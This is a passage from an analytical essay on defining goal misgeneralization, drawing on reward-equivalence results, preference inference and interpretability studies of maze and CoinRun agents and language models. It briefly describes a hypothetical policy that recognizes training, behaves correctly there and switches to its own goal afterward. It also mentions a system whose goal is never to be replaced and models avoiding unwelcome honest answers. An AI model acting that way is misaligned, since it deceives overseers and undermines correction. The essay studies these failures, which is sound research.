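The obvious fix is to accept policies that are close to optimal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes this for a related measure, on the grounds that real agents are never exactly optimal for any non-trivial reward function. Its method picks a random tolerance between 0 and 1, then samples a policy whose expected reward is within that tolerance of the best, for example by stopping training early. A definition would instead need a fixed tolerance, which someone would have to choose.

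Optimality also requires knowledge that an agent may not have. In another of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an agent answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements, and then the wind gauge jams at zero. A robustly capable agent stops relying on the gauge, but only because it has learned about the fault. Without that knowledge, an agent may reason well and still give suboptimal answers. A network with fixed weights has the same policy before and after any shift it can't observe, so it will often fail the requirement however skilled it is.

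Both papers measure how badly an agent fails by how far it is from the optimum. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that this can't distinguish harmful performance from performance that is merely less good than it could be. They use two other reference points:

- The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is the value of what happens if nobody deploys an agent.
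- The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want.

Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

In the gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A score of 3.9 is therefore 0.5-catastrophic, and a score of 8 is better than having no agent.

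By this standard, a CoinRun agent that runs past every coin is no worse than having no agent, while the agent that followed the wrong bot is worse than having none. Both are very far from optimal. A definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't have to measure harm, but we shouldn't treat a large $C$ as evidence of danger.

### Does any policy qualify?

Definition 9 requires the agent to be optimal for "some other" utility function on the new distributions. This is a weak requirement because, as we saw with Hubinger's definitions, every policy is optimal for some utility function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves this for any environment, using a reward function that penalizes every action the policy never takes. Under that reward function, a deterministic policy is the only optimal one. A constant utility function would also work, since it makes every policy optimal.

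The second half of Definition 9 therefore requires only that the agent perform very badly according to $U$. The staller is optimal in rooms 1 and 2, stands still in room 3 and misses the coin. It is also optimal for a utility function that rewards standing still, so it counts as a case of goal misgeneralization. An agent that moves at random in room 3 also counts, provided it was optimal in training. Friedl and colleagues say that the second half ensures the failure isn't just one of capability, but it doesn't ensure this without a restriction on $\tilde U$.

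The utility function doesn't have to be contrived. Levine describes a thermostat that someone has wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns the air conditioner up, which makes the room colder. If the thermostat controlled the heater perfectly before, it now meets Definition 9 with the simple utility "as cold as possible".

Friedl and colleagues' appendix contains two restrictions, but they don't apply either to $\tilde U$ in Definition 9. The first, domain dependence, requires that the optimal policy change when the distribution of the environment's variables changes. Applied to $\tilde U$, it would exclude a constant utility and one that just rewards the agent's actual response to each observation, because the same policy would always be optimal. The second requires that the agent's decision not affect the parts of the environment that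 influence its utility. Friedl and colleagues assume both only for certain theorems about honesty and world models, and their proof of Lemma 1 explicitly works without them.

Domain dependence wouldn't be enough anyway. We could define a utility that matches $U$ in situations like those in training and everywhere else rewards whatever the agent does. Its optimal policies would change with the distribution whenever $U$'s did, at least in the familiar situations.

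### What restriction would be enough?

The proof of Lemma 1 uses a narrower kind of $\tilde U$ than Definition 9 allows, one that is ambiguous with $U$ in training and substantially divergent from it elsewhere. Adding both conditions to Definition 9 would exclude constant utilities. It would also exclude "as cold as possible", since a thermostat with that goal would never have turned on the heater. If we applied the divergence condition to the new distributions themselves, it would also exclude the mouse that wanders a maze with a walled-off corner.

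But the staller would still qualify. A utility that rewards going right in rooms 1 and 2 and standing still in room 3 has the same optimal policies as the coin reward in training, but a different optimal policy afterwards. To exclude the staller, we also have to limit what the utility can depend on.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness already does this, by considering only utility functions of a chosen set of target variables $T$. In the three rooms, let $T$ be the agent's final position (left, middle or right). A utility function that agrees with the coin reward about the best policy in rooms 1 and 2 must give "right" the highest score. The best policy in room 3 is then to go right, so the runner qualifies but the staller no longer does. An agent that moves at random doesn't qualify either.

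An adequate version of Definition 9 would therefore require a single $\tilde U$ that:

1. depends only on outcomes chosen in advance,
2. has the same optimal policies as $U$ in training,
3. makes the agent's policy optimal on the new distributions, where every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ is very suboptimal for $U$.

Lemma 1 would still hold if its $\tilde U$ came from the permitted class. There is no need to exclude rescaled copies of $U$ separately, because they have the same optimal policies as $U$ and so could never satisfy the third condition.

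The result then depends on which outcomes $T$ includes. The staller qualifies again if $T$ includes the room number, but we can miss real goals if $T$ includes too little. For an agent that follows instructions, for example, MacDermott and colleagues note that $T$ needs to include the instruction. The restriction also works less well when a shift makes entirely new outcomes possible. A utility based only on temperature could favor 20 degrees among the temperatures a heater can produce, but score freezing higher still, which only the air conditioner can reach. The thermostat would then qualify after all. Choosing one proxy in advance, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, avoids these problems if we already know which proxy to worry about.

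None of these restrictions distinguishes a wrong goal from a false belief. In Levine's example, a pizza delivery drone sets the pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address. If the map was accurate for every address in training, "take the pizza to the place marked on the map" had the same optimal policies there as the intended goal, and it is a simple utility based on outcomes. The drone therefore meets even the stricter definition, although most people would say it had the right goal and a bad map. As Levine notes, the same behavior fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world, so we can't recover both from behavior without further assumptions.

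## Should the definition compare preferences instead of reward functions?

Langosco and colleagues' prose definition requires the agent to pursue a reward function $R'$ that differs from the intended one, $R$. This requirement is too easy to satisfy, as the example of doubled rewards showed.

### When two reward functions express the same goal

Doubling is easy to spot, but other changes are not. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one can also add a certain kind of bonus without changing which policies are optimal. Let a potential $\Phi$ assign a number to each state. The new reward for moving from state $s$ to state $t$ by action $a$ is

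$$R'(s,a,t)=R(s,a,t)-\Phi(s)+\gamma\,\Phi(t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Researchers call this potential shaping.

Suppose an agent can walk from its starting point to a landing or straight to an exit. From the landing, it can take a coin or leave by the exit. Taking the coin or reaching the exit ends the episode. $R$ gives a reward of 1 for taking the coin. The landing has a potential of 5, everything else has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting.

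| Route | Total under $R$ | Total under $R'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, then coin | 0 + 1 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Landing, then exit | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Straight to the exit | 0 | 0 |

Both reward functions rank the routes alike, because the agent loses the 5 again whenever it leaves the landing. $R'$ looks like the reward function of an agent that seeks landings and avoids coins only when each move is considered separately. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) explains that shaping changes an episode's total reward only by the potential of the initial state, which the policy can't affect. This remains true if the environment's dynamics change.

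Redistribution also changes a reward function without changing the ranking. It moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution.

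Redistribution is a problem for a definition about distribution shift because two reward functions that are equivalent in training can favor different behavior after the shift. Suppose pulling a lever opens the left or the right gate with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either gate, and another gives 2 for the left gate and 0 for the right. A pull is worth 1 on average under both, so both favor it over a guaranteed reward of 0.5. If the right gate later opens 90 percent of the time, a pull is still worth 1 under the first function but only 0.2 under the second, which now favors the guaranteed reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the environment's dynamics change, redistribution can give the second function any expected reward at all.

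We can avoid the problem by ranking outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, instead of policies in one environment. An agent with the second function prefers the left gate to the right, even if it never gets to choose between them in training. Skalse and colleagues show that a ranking of gambles over whole episodes determines the reward function up to scaling, a restricted form of potential shaping, and the rewards for moves that can never occur. Preferences over gambles also determine the relative sizes of the differences in value between outcomes, which a plain ranking leaves out. If someone is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of A and a 10 percent chance of C, then the value of B is nine tenths of the way from C to A.

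A preference-based definition could then say that an agent misgeneralizes its goal if:

1. it competently brings about outcomes that it ranks highly, in training and in the new situations;
2. in training, this leads to outcomes that the intended ranking also favors;
3. in the new situations, its ranking departs from the intended one, and as a result it brings about something much worse by the intended ranking.

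The departure can vary in degree. *STARC* (2023) defines a distance between reward functions that is zero exactly when they rank policies the same way.

This version handles two cases that caused trouble earlier. The CoinRun agent that dies on its way to the coin has the right ranking but lacks skill. The drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because of a bad map presumably ranks "pizza at the customer's door" above "pizza on the highway", so its mistake is a false belief. Both conclusions depend on knowing how the agent ranks outcomes.

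### Behavior does not reveal the ranking

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how to infer people's preferences from their behavior when people make systematic mistakes. Their argument applies equally to machines. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases.

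Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. So even if we knew what an agent would do in every possible situation, we couldn't rule out any reward function.

Take the runner from the three rooms, which goes right even when the coin is on the left. All of these descriptions fit everything it does:

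| What it prefers | How it plans | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Going right | Picks the best action | It has the wrong goal |
| Getting coins | Picks the best action in familiar rooms, goes right in others | It lacks a skill |
| Nothing | Goes right whatever the reward | It has no goal |
| Not going right | Picks the worst action | It has the wrong goal and a perverse planner |

Armstrong and Mindermann see no problem with rescaling because it leaves the preference ordering unchanged. Here the orderings themselves conflict, so comparing preferences instead of reward functions doesn't help.

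The natural response is to choose the simplest description, and the main result of the paper is that this fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The argument runs as follows:

1. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
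2. Given the policy, a few extra lines of code produce a degenerate pair. One such pair has a planner that always outputs the policy and a reward of zero. Another has the policy written out as a reward function and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner also takes very little code. A sensible description is therefore about as simple as one with exactly the opposite preferences.

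Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that a sensible description of a human is much longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias, for example that an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A simple artificial agent may be different, because a short planner paired with the reward "get coins" might describe its behavior compactly. But the degenerate pairs would still be about as short, so simplicity could not identify the right pair.

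They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational or as a plausible preference. We can't get these from observation alone. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about who is incompetent and who is unwilling.

### Other evidence

The theorem assumes that we know only the policy. In practice we often know more, for example when we can tune the network, or when the reward function and search are separate parts of the program, as they were in the planning robots.

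Such evidence often settles the matter, but it depends on further assumptions. Suppose the runner learns to fetch coins on the left after a single lesson. It may always have had the skill and been aiming at something else, or it may have wanted coins all along and had a habit of going right. A better test is a fork with two branches that lead equally far to the right, one of them with a coin. An agent that wants coins should take the branch with the coin, while one that only wants to go right should have no reason to prefer it. A perverse planner could still produce either result, but no engineer would take that explanation seriously. This seems good enough in practice, as long as the definition states which planners it allows.

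Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) state their assumptions explicitly in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had three language models play games about shared resources against scripted partners, and told the models each partner's rule. They then estimated the models' preferences and planning flaws together. They limited the preferences to the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs, and the environment. The planner could look only one step ahead, discount the future, choose noisily, tend to repeat or avoid its last action, or sometimes choose at random. Before seeing any data, they gave more weight to nearly rational planners.

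These restrictions exclude the degenerate pairs. Preferences depend on outcomes, so a reward function can't encode the policy itself, and the planner can't systematically favor the worst action. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguity remains. A small contribution to the common pot could mean that the model gives little weight to its partner, or that it doesn't plan far enough ahead. Their method represents this ambiguity as uncertainty about the preferences.

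They also instructed the models to adopt 23 different sets of priorities and compared the estimated preferences with the instructed ones. The correlation ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across the three games, but the match was much worse in some cases. When they told the models to care only about the environment, which corresponds to a weight of 1, the average estimated weight was 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another.

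### Goals about a larger world

Langosco later called the 2022 definition flawed in many ways, but knew of no alternative without similarly serious flaws. One doubt is whether goals are defined over states of the training environment, as reward functions are. An agent may have an inner model of a larger world, and its goal may concern that world.

For example, suppose developers train a customer-service system on a reward $R$ computed from chat transcripts. The system's goal might be that customers' routers work, or that the company never replaces the system. Neither goal is a function of the transcript, so the goal and $R$ have different domains and are different functions no matter how well the system has generalized.

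Comparing rankings helps somewhat. Every possible world contains some transcript, so we can use $R$ to rank worlds by their transcripts and compare that ranking with the system's own. But $R$ ranks two worlds equally if the customer typed "thanks, that works" in both, even if the router works in only one of them, and the developers surely care about that difference. To compare rankings of whole worlds, we need the developers' own ranking, which the training reward doesn't provide.

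Langosco also questions extending the training reward beyond training at all. In CoinRun this seems harmless because the game's code rewards reaching the coin wherever it is. If the reward comes from people's ratings, no such code exists, and the ratings don't directly determine the reward in new situations. Friedl and colleagues' code checker had this problem, since its training labels fitted both "predict the truth" and "predict the engineer's label". Even when code exists, it shows only what reward the program would give in a situation its programmers may never have considered.

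This makes "wrong" harder to pin down. Some people dislike the word "misgeneralization" because it suggests that there was one natural, correct way to generalize. One suggested alternative was "malgeneralization", for a result that people don't like. The argument for keeping "misgeneralization" is that programmers already judge software by their intent. If software does Y when its programmer meant it to do X, we say that it behaved incorrectly, relative to the programmer's intent.

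That is a reasonable standard, but it makes the intended ranking depend on what people want. In CoinRun, that ranking is easy to establish. If the designers never considered a situation, or would disagree about it, there may be no intended ranking to compare with the agent's, and then the definition cannot be applied.

### Asking systems to choose

Language models make it possible to elicit a ranking by offering choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had them answer only "A" or "B". They put each pair in both orders and fitted a utility with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome, so that

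$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi_N\!\Big((\mu_x-\mu_y)\Big/\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}\Big),$$

where $P(x\succ y)$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ and $\Phi_N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

The largest models preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Presumably no developer wanted that, so it looks like a departure from the intended ranking. But the definition also requires the system to act competently on its ranking, and the evidence for that is weaker. In answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60 percent of the time.

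Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this more directly. They fitted rankings of outcomes for seven models, and these rankings predicted about 94 percent of the choices not used in the fit. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged best. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome over that done for a low-ranked one in 51.2 percent of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since the work they did when urged to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons. They also did worse work when success would fund something plainly harmful, so stated consequences had some effect, but their own detailed rankings had no detectable effect on the quality of their work.

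Other studies raise doubts about whether there is one stable ranking to find:

- In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of responses choosing one of two options from 4.3 to 68.8 percent.
- Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models investments with different risks and returns. The order of preference was fairly stable, but its strength changed when they moved an option in the list or added a clearly inferior third one.
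- Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found patterns that no single ranking with random noise could produce. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better.

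Chawla and colleagues' result is compatible with the low rate of cycles in the largest models, partly because Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test. To pass it, a model that chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time must choose A over C at least 70 percent of the time. A model that chooses A over C only 60 percent of the time fails the test, but its preferences don't form a cycle. Needing several rankings to explain a model's choices also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has several sets of values. It took the equivalent of almost five rankings to explain one model's answers about which of two cities had more people, although cities have only one correct order by population.

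Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies here, on a smaller scale. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, we can call this either a bias or a preference for first options. Mazeika and colleagues average out this effect, which is sensible but relies on a normative assumption. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) adds that the preferences may belong to the persona a model adopts rather than the model itself. If so, we would have to hold the persona fixed when comparing rankings before and after a shift.

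Choices that the system has to act on seem more useful. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty describe later actions substantially better than stated preferences do. Abels and colleagues found that their models valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own in standard questionnaires, but hardly at all in the games. The questionnaire results didn't reliably predict play, but a model of preferences and planning fitted to one game had some predictive power in the others. Brown and Young's maze experiments already measure reinforcement learning agents' choices in a similar way, by recording which of two objects an agent reaches first.

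A preference-based definition could use such measurements if researchers chose the outcomes in advance, stated which planning errors they allow, and checked that the ranking predicts what the system does in new situations. Buchanan and Foster offer a way to check the method itself. They fine-tuned a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched that target.

To compare preferences, researchers would still need to know the intended ranking. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The models generally picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. Wang and colleagues point out that training often rewards models for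 doing tedious work, so training objectives don't easily explain the aversion. Developers would probably object to a model that avoids giving unwelcome answers, but it's much less clear that they ever had a view on whether it should prefer writing metaphors to sorting lists.

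## Should the definition refer to goals represented inside the network?

Inferring a system's preferences from its behavior requires assumptions about how it plans. Finding the goal inside the network would make some of those assumptions unnecessary. But a network may contain nothing that corresponds to a goal, and researchers who write about internal goals define them in different ways.

### Search and prediction

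Hubinger and colleagues treat a goal as the objective function that guides an internal search and is "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system carries out such a search depends on its algorithm, so good behavior alone can't establish that it does. In their comparison, plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected, while humans also search for ways to achieve their objectives. If goal misgeneralization required a wrong objective of this internal kind, called a mesa-objective, a policy made entirely of learned heuristics could never be an example, however well it performed.

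Their underlying worry was about systems that push coherently toward an unsafe objective, and they assumed that search provides enough structure for this. In a footnote, they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define goal misgeneralization by behavior, as when a policy in new situations "competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one". They define internally represented goals separately. A policy has such goals if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favored set of outcomes. The predictions and the favored outcomes may be implicit in the network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input).

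They considered a stricter definition, closer to Hubinger and colleagues', that would require an internal reward, value or utility function. They decided against it because it is hard to specify what would qualify. Their own definition also uses a vague word, "consistently". They suggest reading it strictly, so that a policy has to pursue an outcome even when the outcome isn't useful for anything else. Under that reading, an agent that collects keys only to open chests would not have keys as a goal.

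PlaNet, an agent that plans with learned models, is the clearest illustration. It generates many possible action sequences, uses a transition model to predict where each leads, and adds up the rewards that a reward model predicts along the way.

| System | Mesa-objective? | Internally represented goal? | Can it misgeneralize its goal, by Ngo and colleagues' behavioral definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
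| Planner with a learned reward model, such as PlaNet | Yes | Yes, if the reward model robustly represents outcomes | Yes |
| Network that predicts outcomes implicitly and has no separate score | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Policy made of heuristics | No | No | Yes |

Real networks can be hard to place in this table. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto goal squares. Some of its channels encode which way a box will move from each square, and the connections between them encode how each push changes a box's position. The network extends plans forward from the boxes and backward from the goals. When a plan runs into an obstacle, negative values erase its last few steps so that another route can emerge. The network fits Ngo and colleagues' definition well. It nearly fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition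 too, but it is less clear that anything in the network counts as an explicit objective function.

### What a representation could tell us

Suppose every door in an agent's training mazes is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, and agents with either objective can behave identically. Their behavior differs only when the doors are blue and other objects are red. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to show how a learned objective can go wrong without anyone noticing. If the agent chooses its route by scoring plans, we could learn its objective from its scoring function before it sees a blue door.

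The distinction between goals and capabilities is also useful in practice when an agent has separate parts. Ngo and colleagues consider a planner like PlaNet whose reward model is biased. A better transition model would make capability failures less likely, but it could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong outcome. With separate parts, we could also tell a wrong goal from a false belief, which we couldn't do from the behavior of the drone with the bad map.

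Ngo and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which behavior is misleading. Training rewards one action, but two policies start with an internal reward function that favors a different one. The first policy considers only immediate reward, so it takes the action it favors until training changes it to take the rewarded one. The second plans far ahead and can tell that it is in training. It takes the rewarded action during training, so training doesn't change its goal, and it switches to the action it favors once training ends. Both policies behave correctly by the end of training. A test that the second policy recognizes as a test wouldn't reveal the difference, but examining its internal reward function might.

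### Reasons not to require one

These are good reasons to look inside a network, but they don't show that a definition should require a goal to be represented there. Shah and colleagues require neither an internal representation nor a "desire". Their agent that followed the wrong bot would have collected the same penalties whether it was planning or following a reflex. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without learned internal search, and that their experiments don't demonstrate such search. A definition that required internal search would therefore leave open whether CoinRun is a case of goal misgeneralization.

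Some philosophical theories of desire also don't require internal structure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses theories that define desire by how a system is disposed to behave, or by how we can best interpret it. It calls them "representationally lightweight" and concludes that they allow a range of artificial systems to have beliefs and desires.

Looking inside a policy can also be useful when it contains no represented goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of a decision-tree policy, which people can read as a set of rules. The agent learned to reach a goal in a small gridworld with lava. Its rules indicated that it would fail if the goal or the lava moved, and tests confirmed this. The case study presents the failure as goal misgeneralization, but the agent got stuck, which looks more like a loss of capability. The rules made the failure predictable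 but didn't settle which of the two it was.

### Two candidate goals in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had two outputs, an actor and a critic, on top of one shared convolutional network. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the algorithm uses the critic's estimates when adjusting the actor.

To see what affected the critic's value estimates, Langosco and colleagues compared them for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall but hadn't yet passed it, so an actor guided by those estimates should have stayed there or come back. Instead, the agent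 ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

The agent has two candidate goals, "reach the wall" and "go right", and neither is to reach the coin. The critic's estimate is the closest thing to an explicit score, but the actor doesn't use it to choose actions, so the estimate is neither a mesa-objective nor an internally represented goal in Ngo and colleagues' sense.

We can also read the critic's output as a belief. The critic is trained to predict reward, and in training the coin was always beside the wall, so a high estimate there may be a false prediction that reward is coming. The lower estimates beyond the wall are even weaker evidence of the agent's goal, since it had never been there in training. "Go right" describes what the actor does, but the experiment doesn't show whether the network represents it. Someone who searched inside this network for its goal could easily have found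 the critic's estimate and predicted the wrong behavior.

### Editing the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the top-right corner.

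They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. They concluded that the agent has several goals and that context affects which one it pursues.

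About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By inspection, they found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then intervened in several ways:

- They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, this changed the agent's most likely action at the split in 11 percent of 200 mazes. When it was in a different place, the figure was 40 percent.
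- They set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although some places were hard to steer it to.
- They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding it had no effect.

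The 11 channels aren't the whole mechanism. Mini and colleagues measured how likely the agent was to go straight to a target, using an average of its action probabilities along the path. In 13-by-13 mazes, this measure was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11, but it was higher when they put real cheese at the target.

The channels described as goal representations could simply record where the cheese is. Convincing someone that their keys are in the kitchen will send them there without changing what they want. The cheese vector fits this reading, since subtracting it often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese.

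Even so, the finding helps to test whether these agents fail simply because they can't recognize the object they were trained to reach. CoinRun left that question open, because Trinh and colleagues concluded that the CoinRun agent doesn't represent the coin at all. The maze agent does track the cheese, but it still often goes elsewhere. *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze Solving Policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels have a clear meaning such as "go up" or "go right". These directions lead to the cheese when it is in the training region, but often lead to the top right when it is outside. At least part of the failure therefore seems to arise after the network has located the cheese, so a simple failure to recognize it is an unlikely explanation.

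This arrangement may be specific to one network. *How Does an Agent With Multiple Goals Choose a Target* extends the work to an agent with several targets and finds no channels specialized for selecting them. Instead, strongly negative activations mark the regions of interest and become much more positive as the agent collects the items there.

### A language model's map and plans

Arghal and colleagues, whose language model picked up useless keys, also studied it with probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict something from a network's activations. With these probes, they tried to reconstruct the grid, square by square, from activations recorded just before the model began to reason.

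A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70 percent of squares correctly, and 75.7 percent on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe identified 39.1 percent. The probe with a hidden layer usually labeled the true goal square as the goal, but it also labeled neighboring squares as goals. Its best guess was less than two steps from the true position on average, even on the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 82.5 percent were. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many errors came from an imprecise representation of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

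This is a sensible way to separate beliefs from goals, but the results are less impressive than they look. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9 percent of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid explained the model's behavior better than its supposed beliefs did. The 57.9 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a move that is wrong on the real grid would be optimal on the decoded map by chance. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often optimal. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit when they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but more candidates also make it easier for a move to count as optimal.

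They tested for plans by training another probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Their best probe got the first move right 66.5 percent of the time using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, and 41.5 percent of the time using activations recorded before. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The earlier activations were better for predicting longer plans, but the probe still got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3 percent of cases. The rate for random guessing is 0.1 percent, but that is a weak baseline because paths through a grid are far from random.

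Interventions were less successful. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, didn't change the model's behavior. Replacing them in every layer at once did, but only at the part of the prompt that described the grid or just before the model answered. Replacing them at the grid description is close to giving the model a different grid to read. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the representations they decoded cause the behavior.

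*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) makes more progress by using interventions. It identifies "goal heads", parts of a language model whose combined output carries information about the context and the model's next actions, and reports that interventions at particular points can change the model's course of action. The paper also contrasts purely behavioral definitions with philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs and desires are real internal representations that cause action.

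### Is there anything objective to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that an internal measure of goal-directedness would be no more objective than a behavioral one. One reason they give is that different systems can implement the same goal in radically different ways, and a single system may implement it in several ways. Another is that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse could learn to search for cheese while representing only "something yellow".

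Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and gave the networks' raw weights to a second classifier, which had to identify the task each had learned. Once there were enough networks to draw a conclusion, the second classifier did no better than chance, whether it was linear or nonlinear. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier's own biases might explain the result, but argue that the deeper reason is that networks don't directly encode goals.

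The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Mini and colleagues and Arghal and colleagues studied activations, which show what a network is computing in a particular situation. Raw weights are much harder to compare. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what the network does, so the same position in two networks may have different functions. The experiment's networks also only sorted points into classes, so they are a strange place to look for goals.

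The argument about different implementations counts against a universal goal detector, but it doesn't prevent researchers from studying one network at a time, as Mini and colleagues did. Anyone who repeats their swaps on the same network should find that moving the cheese in the donor maze affects the result, however they define a goal.

The yellow-seeking mouse supports the case for looking inside the network. If a mouse represents only "something yellow", it may run to a yellow gem when the cheese is elsewhere, much as Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. Someone looking for a proxy goal would hope to find this kind of incomplete representation of the goal. But the representation alone doesn't settle whether we should say that the mouse wants yellow things, or that it wants cheese and recognizes it poorly.

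Rajcic and Søgaard have a better argument against requiring a representation. They cite research suggesting that mice encode their progress through a task and needn't explicitly represent the goal to reach it. A capable network might work the same way. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and most experiments need no more than that.

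### When is a feature a goal and not just information?

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that we need to know a system's attitudes as well as which concepts it represents, since a goal is roughly a desire and a model of the world is roughly a set of beliefs. A feature for "cheese" could be part of either.

At a minimum, the system must use the feature. *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes internal states that merely carry usable information from those that affect later processing or behavior, and telling them apart requires intervention. The intervention must also be selective. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires that it produce the intended course of events without broadly corrupting other information, and that its effect differ from that of random or wrongly targeted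 edits. Mini and colleagues' swaps come close to this standard, while Arghal and colleagues' single-layer interventions fail even the minimum requirement.

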